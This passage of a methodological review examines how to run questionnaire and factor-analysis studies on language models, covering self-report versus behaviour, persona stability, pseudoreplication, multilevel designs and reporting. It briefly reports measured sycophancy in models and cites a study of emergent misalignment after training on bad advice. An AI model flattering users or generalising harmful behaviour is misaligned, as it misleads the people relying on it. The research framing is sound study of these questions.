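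Eleven models are enough to refute the claim that self-reports predict behaviour in every model, because one exception is sufficient and the study found several. Its results are therefore strong evidence against homogeneity, though they provide little information about how self-reports and behaviour are related across models in general.

### One conversation or two

Kocielnik and colleagues call a design "within-session" when the questionnaire and the task share a conversation, and "between-session" when each has its own. These terms are unrelated to the within-model and between-model slopes. Either design can give a correlation for each model, but the model has its self-report in context during the task only in the within-session design.

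For sycophancy, the average within-model correlation between intention and behaviour fell from 0.47 when both were measured in the same conversation to −0.07 when they were measured in separate conversations. The correlation between attitude and behaviour on the honesty task fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, and the other two tasks changed little. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive average across tasks in separate conversations. Claude 4.5 Haiku's average fell from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen3-235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

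The questionnaire changed the behaviour it was meant to predict. Without a questionnaire, models changed their answers to the moral dilemmas about 55% of the time. The rate fell to 43% after questions about deferring to the user, and almost to zero after questions about independent judgement. Even the Big Five questionnaire reduced it to 17%, and raised the average number of cards in the card game from 8.9 to 13.2. A model's average behaviour therefore depends on what came earlier in the conversation, which clearly violates stationarity.

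The researchers repeated the comparison with 30 personas instead of the 27 settings. The self-reports became more repeatable, with the correlation between two openness scores from separate conversations rising from 0.01 to 0.61. But their correlation with behaviour did not become stronger overall. In separate conversations, the honesty correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38, and no model's average correlation became positive.

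### How conversation history affects variability

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested whether earlier answers make later ones more stable. Using their framework, PERSIST, they gave open-weight models the Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. For each question they calculated the standard deviation of a model's answers across runs. The temperature was zero, so the variation came mainly from changes in the input, such as the order or wording of the questions.

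Reordering the questions alone changed the answers. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. This is possible because each question followed the earlier ones in the same conversation, so a new order gave the model different text to continue.

To isolate the effect of history, the researchers asked paraphrased questions with and without the earlier exchanges. History increased variability in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and reduced it in the four larger ones, though the paper's abstract mentions only the increase. Across all 23 models, the effect of history correlated with model size at −0.51.

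The evidence for the larger models is weaker than the reported significance level (p < 0.001) suggests. The test cannot give a p-value below 0.125 with only four pairs of numbers, so it must have counted individual questions as separate observations. All four models may have become more consistent, but four models are too few to show what large models do in general.

The results give another reason to doubt homogeneity, since the same history can make one model's answers more variable and another's less. They do not show what happens to the correlations between items. A standard deviation can rise because whole runs shift towards one character or because each answer moves independently, and only the first would produce a trait-like factor. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour. Their results show that answers depend on the input,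 but a model whose answers change with the order of questions could still differ reliably from other models.

### Stable profiles and unstable differences

In their earlier study, Kovač and colleagues distinguished two kinds of stability. They had 21 models answer a 40-item questionnaire on ten personal values, such as benevolence, tradition and power. Each model first held a short conversation about an unrelated topic, such as chess or grammar. They then presented each item separately after that conversation, so the answers did not influence one another. In some conditions the model answered as one of 60 characters from Tolkien's books or one of 50 well-known real people.

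- **Rank-order stability** compares the personas with each other. If Gandalf values tradition more than Gollum does after a conversation about chess, does he still do so after one about grammar?
- **Ipsative stability** compares the values of one respondent. If Gandalf values benevolence more than power after the first conversation, does he still do so after the second?

The same scores can show a stable profile within each character and an unstable order between characters. Suppose every character always ranks benevolence first, tradition second and power third, but the small differences between characters change with every topic. Each character's profile is then perfectly stable, while the order of the characters on any one value is close to random.

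Something like this happened in Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, the most stable of the models. As the conversation before the questionnaire grew from 3 to 43 messages, its rank-order stability across Tolkien's characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16, but the stability of each character's own profile stayed high. Kovač and colleagues found that the characters had drifted towards a similar profile.

If the correlation between two topics is roughly the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between characters, and the rest of the variance stayed the same, those differences would have lost about three quarters of their variance in this drift. A researcher who saw only the stable profiles would have missed this. So evidence that each persona is self-consistent does not show that a set of personas will keep the differences between personas that a factor analysis needs.

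Kovač and colleagues also compared the models with people. Rank-order stability was 0.57 in children followed from age 10 to 12 and 0.66 in adults followed from 20 to 28. Stability was lower in every model, although only the topic of conversation had changed.

These models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues tested seven newer models in December 2025, and the point in the conversation explained none of the variance in the personas' ADHD questionnaire scores and 1.3% of the variance in ratings of their text. But those personas differed widely in the symptoms being measured, so their scores could move closer together without changing order. The order of 60 characters known only by name can change much more easily.

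Between turns 6 and 18, the average gap between ratings of the high-ADHD and low-ADHD personas narrowed by about 3.7 points on a 36-point scale. The size of the change differed between models. Ratings of the high-ADHD persona fell by 5.5 points in GPT-5.1 and by 1.6 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ratings of the moderate persona fell by 4.7 points in GPT-5.1 and rose by 0.3 in Gemini 3 Pro. How ratings change over a conversation in one model is therefore a poor guide to how they change in another, even when both start from the same persona.

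## How can a study keep runs, personas and models apart?

Kocielnik and colleagues could separate relations within models from relations between them because they recorded which model and which setting produced each row. Researchers who plan a factor analysis also need to record the persona, prompt wording, item and run. Before they collect data, they need to decide what they want to learn about, because this determines what counts as a respondent.

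### Choosing the target

A questionnaire study of language models can have one of three targets:

| Target | Respondent in the factor analysis | What extra runs improve |
|---|---|---|
| One model's answers under one prompt | The conversation, if it contains all the items. With fresh contexts there is none | The estimated probability of each answer |
| A simulated population | The persona | The estimate of each persona's average answers |
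| A population of models | The model | The estimate of each model's average answers |

In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (*Behavior Research Methods*, 2026), Lin distinguishes between units of observation, experimental units and units of analysis. The unit of observation is one answer to one item. The experimental unit is the smallest thing that researchers sample or manipulate independently, such as a model or a prompt. The unit of analysis is the level at which they draw conclusions. If researchers ask each of 25 models the same item 20 times and average each model's answers, they have 500 observations but 25 units of analysis.

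Pseudoreplication means counting observations as experimental units, as in Lin's example of 1,000 completions treated as 1,000 participants. Whether this makes the confidence intervals too narrow depends on the claim. If the answers have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of their average is about 0.03, which is correct for claims about this model under this prompt. For claims about language models in general, the 1,000 completions are a sample of one model, which is too few to calculate a standard error.

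Some recent studies choose their units with this in mind. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied how training a model on bad advice in one area changes its behaviour in others, and treated each question as one unit even when the model had answered it 50 times. Asseri and Asseri calculated several of their intervals by resampling 12 matched persona profiles rather than the repeated calls. They note that these intervals do not generalise to real people or other ways of wording a persona, because the profiles are not a sample of either.

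If a study measures one model under one prompt, the number of runs it needs depends only on how precise the estimate should be. Lin suggests, for instance, sampling until the 95% confidence interval extends no more than 0.2 points on either side of the average on a five-point scale. For the item "I worry about things" in the earlier example, where the answers had a variance of 0.29, that would take about 28 runs.

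### Crossing the sources of variation

In a crossed design, every model answers every item as every persona, under every wording, several times. If each model had its own personas instead, a difference between two models could come from either the models or the personas. A crossed pilot study with 25 models, 20 personas, 4 wordings, 50 items and 3 runs would need 300,000 answers, somewhat more than the 258,097 that Contreras collected.

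For a single item, researchers can then divide each answer into parts:

y = μ + M + P + W + MP + MW + PW + MPW + ε

Here μ is the overall average, and M, P and W are how far the model, the persona and the wording raise or lower the answer. Terms such as MP and MW are the effects of particular combinations. MP is large if one model makes shy characters much more anxious than other models do, and MW is large if a wording raises one model's answers but not another's. ε is the variation between runs. An analysis of all the items together would have further terms, such as one for each model's stable reactions to particular items.

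Researchers need at least two runs of every combination to separate MPW from ε. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crossed five sources of variation, including patients, models and prompt templates, which gives 31 effects. It had only one value for each combination, so the analysis could not separate the interaction of all five sources from error. Suchecki and Florès asked each persona each question three times, which was enough to estimate the variance between personas separately from the variance between calls.

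The different wordings also have to be versions of the same question, so *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires the task, content and answer format to stay the same across prompt variants. It treats items, prompt variants and repetitions as random samples, so averaging over more of them reduces the error they cause. It treats temperature and the model as fixed. More answers at one temperature therefore do not show what would happen at another, and the approach suits a study of particular models but not one about models in general.

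Generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory, uses these variances to plan a study. Suppose the target is a population of models, tested without personas. The share of the variance in their average answers that reflects stable differences between models is

G = σ²(M) / (σ²(M) + σ²(MW)/n(w) + σ²(ε)/(n(w) × n(r)))

where n(w) is the number of wordings and n(r) the number of runs with each wording. If the variances are 0.10 for models, 0.10 for the combination of model and wording, and 0.30 for runs, the results are:

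| Wordings | Runs per wording | Answers per model and item | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 0.83 |

More runs reduce only the last term, so they are a poor substitute for more wordings. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test of cultural values for language models, cites an analysis by Žatuchin in which increasing repetitions from 1 to 20 raised the coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

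*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found an extreme case with probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. Only 0.8% of the variance in the probes' scores was attributable to the model. Averaging over different prompts around the items made the scores more reliable, but averaging over more items did not. The study's 36 prompts combined six variants of one part with six of another. The estimated reliability was 0.257 when the analysis accounted for this crossing and 0.629 when it treated the prompts as unrelated.

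With few models, estimates of these coefficients are very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on four benchmarks with four scaffolds (the software around a model) and obtained a coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The models' scores could therefore be anything from useless to highly reliable. A simulation can reveal this problem. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) generated artificial studies of the same size as the real one, in which all five instruments measured the same preferences. Any apparent disagreement between the instruments in these simulations was due to chance, so it served as a baseline for the real result.

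### How much do repeated runs add?

The survey statistician Leslie Kish described the cost of repeated measurements by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of runs per model, and the ICC is the share of variance between models. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent rows that would estimate the overall average equally well. With 25 models and 30 runs each, there are 750 rows:

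| ICC | Design effect | Effective sample size | Reliability of the models' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 27.1 | 28 | 0.996 |
| 0.03 | 1.87 | 401 | 0.48 |

With an ICC of 0.90, a model's later runs add little information beyond its first. The effective sample size for 25 models cannot exceed 25/0.90, or 27.8, however many times each model is run.

The figure of 401 describes the precision of the average over all models, not the number of respondents a factor analysis would have. A factor analysis between models depends on how their averages on different items vary together, and there are 25 models in both cases.

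The low ICC is worse for the factor analysis because the models hardly differ, so about half of the variance in their averages is noise from the runs, even with 30 runs per model. If two such items truly correlated at 0.60 across models, the observed correlation would be about 0.29. Raising the reliability of the averages to 0.90 would take about 290 runs per model.

### Remedies and their limits

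The simplest remedy for pseudoreplication is to average each model's runs, as in Contreras's table of 25 rows. Lin notes that if all models have the same number of runs, averaging is equivalent to fitting a multilevel model when the goal is to estimate averages.

Some items appeared twice in the 45 questionnaires used by Plisiecki and colleagues, and these repeats show how much averaging can help. When 50 models answered the same three items twice, their single answers correlated at 0.55 between the two occasions. For 35 other repeated items, each model's average over the items correlated at 0.915. These figures are only roughly comparable because the items differ. The higher figure also does not show that the models have stable traits, because averaging does not remove a response bias that affects all the items.

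A multilevel model keeps the individual answers and estimates the variation at each level. If every run includes the same items, it needs crossed effects for run and item, because two answers can be similar if they come from the same run or respond to the same item. Lin suggests at least 20 or so language models for stable estimates of the variances.

Cluster-robust standard errors leave the estimates unchanged but calculate their uncertainty from differences between whole models, not individual rows. With fewer than about 20 models, these standard errors tend to be too small, and Lin recommends bias-corrected versions. Didenko and colleagues cite a stricter threshold of about 50 from the economists Cameron and Miller. They write that with 11 to 20 models, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% will have an actual rate of 8 to 12%.

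A cluster bootstrap draws whole models at random, with replacement, and repeats the analysis on each new sample to see how much the results vary. Lin recommends it as a check, not as the main remedy for a small sample. With 25 models, each new sample contains about 16 different ones on average, so the factors of a long questionnaire may change a lot from sample to sample.

Lin advises treating results from fewer than five models as a description of those models only. A study can also have fewer distinct models than model names. In Didenko and colleagues' study of 20 models, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT chose the same options in the same proportions on all 214 items that both answered, so the study effectively had 19 models.

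### Items are a sample too

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) describes a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964. Two experimenters each choose some nouns and verbs and test how well people do with them. One finds that people do better with nouns, and the other finds that they do better with verbs. Both results are statistically significant, although nouns and verbs are equally easy overall. The experimenters tested enough people, but they drew conclusions about all nouns and verbs from a few examples. Clark (1973) called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

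Ball and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-4, which is several generations older than the models of 2026. They gave it lists of the words "mango" and "peach" and asked how often "mango" appeared. With 15 words in the list, GPT-4 was right 61.2% of the time, but a slight rewording of the question raised this to 88.6%. With 20 words, its accuracy fell from 48.2% to 29.6% when the words were changed to "airedale" and "aspidistra". Each figure comes from 500 trials, so the margin of error from the random choice of lists is less than five percentage points. A study that used one wording and one pair of words would have reported a precise but misleading figure for counting in general.

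The same applies to questionnaires. *GYROval* has 225 vignettes, short scenarios with two reasonable courses of action that reflect opposing values. Each of the 20 models answered every vignette 30 or 50 times at temperature zero. A model's answers to the same vignette were nearly always identical, with a median ICC of 0.985 (here the share of variance between vignettes). The models each gave 6,338 to 11,200 usable answers, but their effective sample sizes were 214 to 296. Treating the 6,750 answers from 30 runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

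Didenko and colleagues therefore use the vignette as the unit of analysis. They calculate the confidence intervals for their main results by resampling vignettes while keeping the same 20 models, so the intervals account for the choice of vignettes but not of models. Generalising to other models as well would require resampling the models. Even 225 vignettes may be too few to detect small differences. Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 would typically take about 1,000 items.

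More runs also cannot correct a flaw in the items. In 129 of the 141 vignettes where Didenko and colleagues could classify the options automatically, the option that raised the score came second. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore appear to hold particular values, however many times it was run. Presenting each vignette in both orders would prevent this but require twice as many prompts.

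In a factor analysis the items are the columns, so the choice of items can change the factors. To check, researchers can write two separate sets of items for the same traits and see whether both sets produce the same factors and the same ranking of the models.

### Factor analysis at two levels

The tutorial *Fitting CFA models with multilevel data* recommends a two-level model for hypotheses about both levels. It explains that a factor model with cluster-robust corrections is still fitted to the total covariance matrix, which mixes the levels, so correcting the standard errors does not separate them.

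This model splits the total covariance matrix into between and within parts, following the law of total covariance, and gives each part its own factors. In the notation of *Relating Measurement Invariance, Cross-Level Invariance, and Multilevel Reliability*,

Σ(between) = Λ(between) Φ(between) Λ(between)′ + Θ(between)

and the equation for Σ(within) has the same form. Λ contains the loadings, Φ the variances and covariances of the factors, and Θ the variance that the factors leave unexplained.

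Because fresh-context runs under a fixed prompt have no covariance, there is nothing to factor-analyse at the level of runs. Researchers can use personas as the lower level and models as the upper one. Each row then contains one model's answers as one persona, averaged over wordings and runs. The analysis has five steps:

1. **Calculate the ICC of each item.** *Using iMCFA to Perform the CFA, Multilevel CFA, and Maximum Model* describes a procedure by the statistician Bengt Muthén that uses these values to decide whether a two-level model is necessary. If an item's average hardly differs between models, it says little about how models differ.
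2. **Separate the covariances.** For the within matrix, subtract each model's average from its rows and calculate the covariances of what remains. For the between matrix, calculate the covariances of the models' averages. These still contain some variation from the personas, which two-level software removes.
3. **Fit a factor model to each matrix.** The number of factors may differ, and factors that look similar may combine different items.
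4. **Compare the loadings.** Match the factors from the two levels and calculate their Tucker congruence, φ = Σλ(b)λ(w) / √(Σλ(b)² × Σλ(w)²), where λ(b) and λ(w) are an item's loadings between and within models. Contreras treats values of at least 0.95 as equivalent.
5. **Test whether the loadings are equal.** Fit both levels together, first with separate loadings and then with the same loadings at both levels. If the second model fits significantly worse, the structures differ.

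*The Construct of Job Insecurity at Multiple Levels*, a study of employees in different organisations, illustrates the first step. Its items had an average ICC of 0.39 in Spain and 0.08 in Austria. Given a possible cut-off of 0.10, the Spanish data clearly justified a two-level analysis, but the Austrian results needed more caution.

The estimate of the ICC should allow for noise in the averages, which Harry and colleagues' figures did not. Xiao and colleagues used a suitable formula:

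ICC = (MS(between) − MS(within)) / (MS(between) + (k − 1) × MS(within))

MS stands for mean square, a measure of variation from analysis of variance, and k is the number of rows per unit. When scores are completely random, the two mean squares are equal on average, so the ICC is about zero.

Tucker congruence ignores differences in the overall size of the loadings, which is reasonable because the same factor can vary more at one level than at the other. But congruence can be fairly high for different factors if all the items load in the same direction. For example, loadings of 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3 have a congruence of 0.66 with loadings of 0.3, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8, although the strong and weak items have changed places. The test of equal loadings accounts for sampling error, but with few models it may miss a real difference.

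*Testing strong factorial invariance using three-level structural equation modeling* links the last step to measurement invariance, which requires equal loadings at both levels and factors that account for all the differences between models' true averages. Equal loadings at both levels do not prove invariance, because the within matrix is an average over models that may differ. With enough personas, researchers can check for such differences by factor-analysing each model separately.

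### How many units does each level need?

The textbook rule of five respondents per item would require 250 personas and 250 models for a 50-item questionnaire. The 20 personas in the pilot study are enough for a rough estimate of the variances but not for a factor analysis.

Writing 250 personas is easy, but they have to be distinct. If 25 models answer as the same 250 personas, the table has 6,250 rows but only 250 personas. Standard two-level software assumes that rows from different models are independent, so it will overestimate the precision of the within-model results. Drawing a separate random set of personas from a large pool for each model would avoid this.

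Few studies can include 250 models. Zierahn and colleagues came close with 244, but these belonged to only 49 families. With 25 models and 50 items, the between-model matrix cannot have the full rank that the standard likelihood-ratio test requires. Researchers with so few models can analyse a short scale of perhaps six items, or treat the between-model factors as a description of their sample. But a short scale does not reduce the chance correlations between 25 models.

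### Shuffling the runs

Because answers given in fresh contexts are independent, researchers can run a simple check. They shuffle the answers to each item separately among the 30 runs of one model under one prompt. They do the same for every other combination of model and prompt, then repeat the factor analysis. Doing all this 1,000 times shows how much the results vary by chance.

Shuffling in this way doesn't change each model's average on every item, so the covariances between those averages stay the same. It only breaks the links between answers in the same run. If each item is asked in a fresh context, there should be no such links, and the original solution should look like the shuffled ones. If the items share a conversation and the original solution falls outside the shuffled range, the answers within a run depend on each other.

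The check works best on the within-model covariances. Suppose two items, each with an ICC of 0.90, correlate at 0.60 between models and 0.50 between runs of the same model. Shuffling reduces the within-model correlation from 0.50 to about zero, but the pooled correlation only from 0.59 to 0.54. A researcher who looked only at the pooled factors could miss the dependence. With 25 models and 30 runs each, chance correlations within models are typically around 0.04, so even weak dependence should be detectable if it is similar across models.

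If fresh-context data fail the check, the rows probably share an unintended setting, such as a reused random seed. Shuffling cannot reveal every fault. Lin warns that some research software stores a reply and returns it whenever it receives the same request, so repeated runs are copies rather than new samples. The answers would then vary too little.

Researchers should not shuffle answers across personas or models, because this would remove the differences they want to study. In single-conversation data, the check can show that answers depend on each other but not why. To find the cause, researchers need to change the order of the items or fix some of the answers in advance.

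### What to report

- The target of the study, and what counts as one respondent.
- The number of models, developers, personas, wordings, items and runs, as well as the total number of answers.
- The model versions, dates, temperatures, seeds and exact prompts, and whether the items shared a conversation.
- The ICC of each item, with the level it refers to.
- The loadings within and between models, their congruence, and the result of the shuffling check.
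- The units behind each confidence interval, such as items, personas or models.
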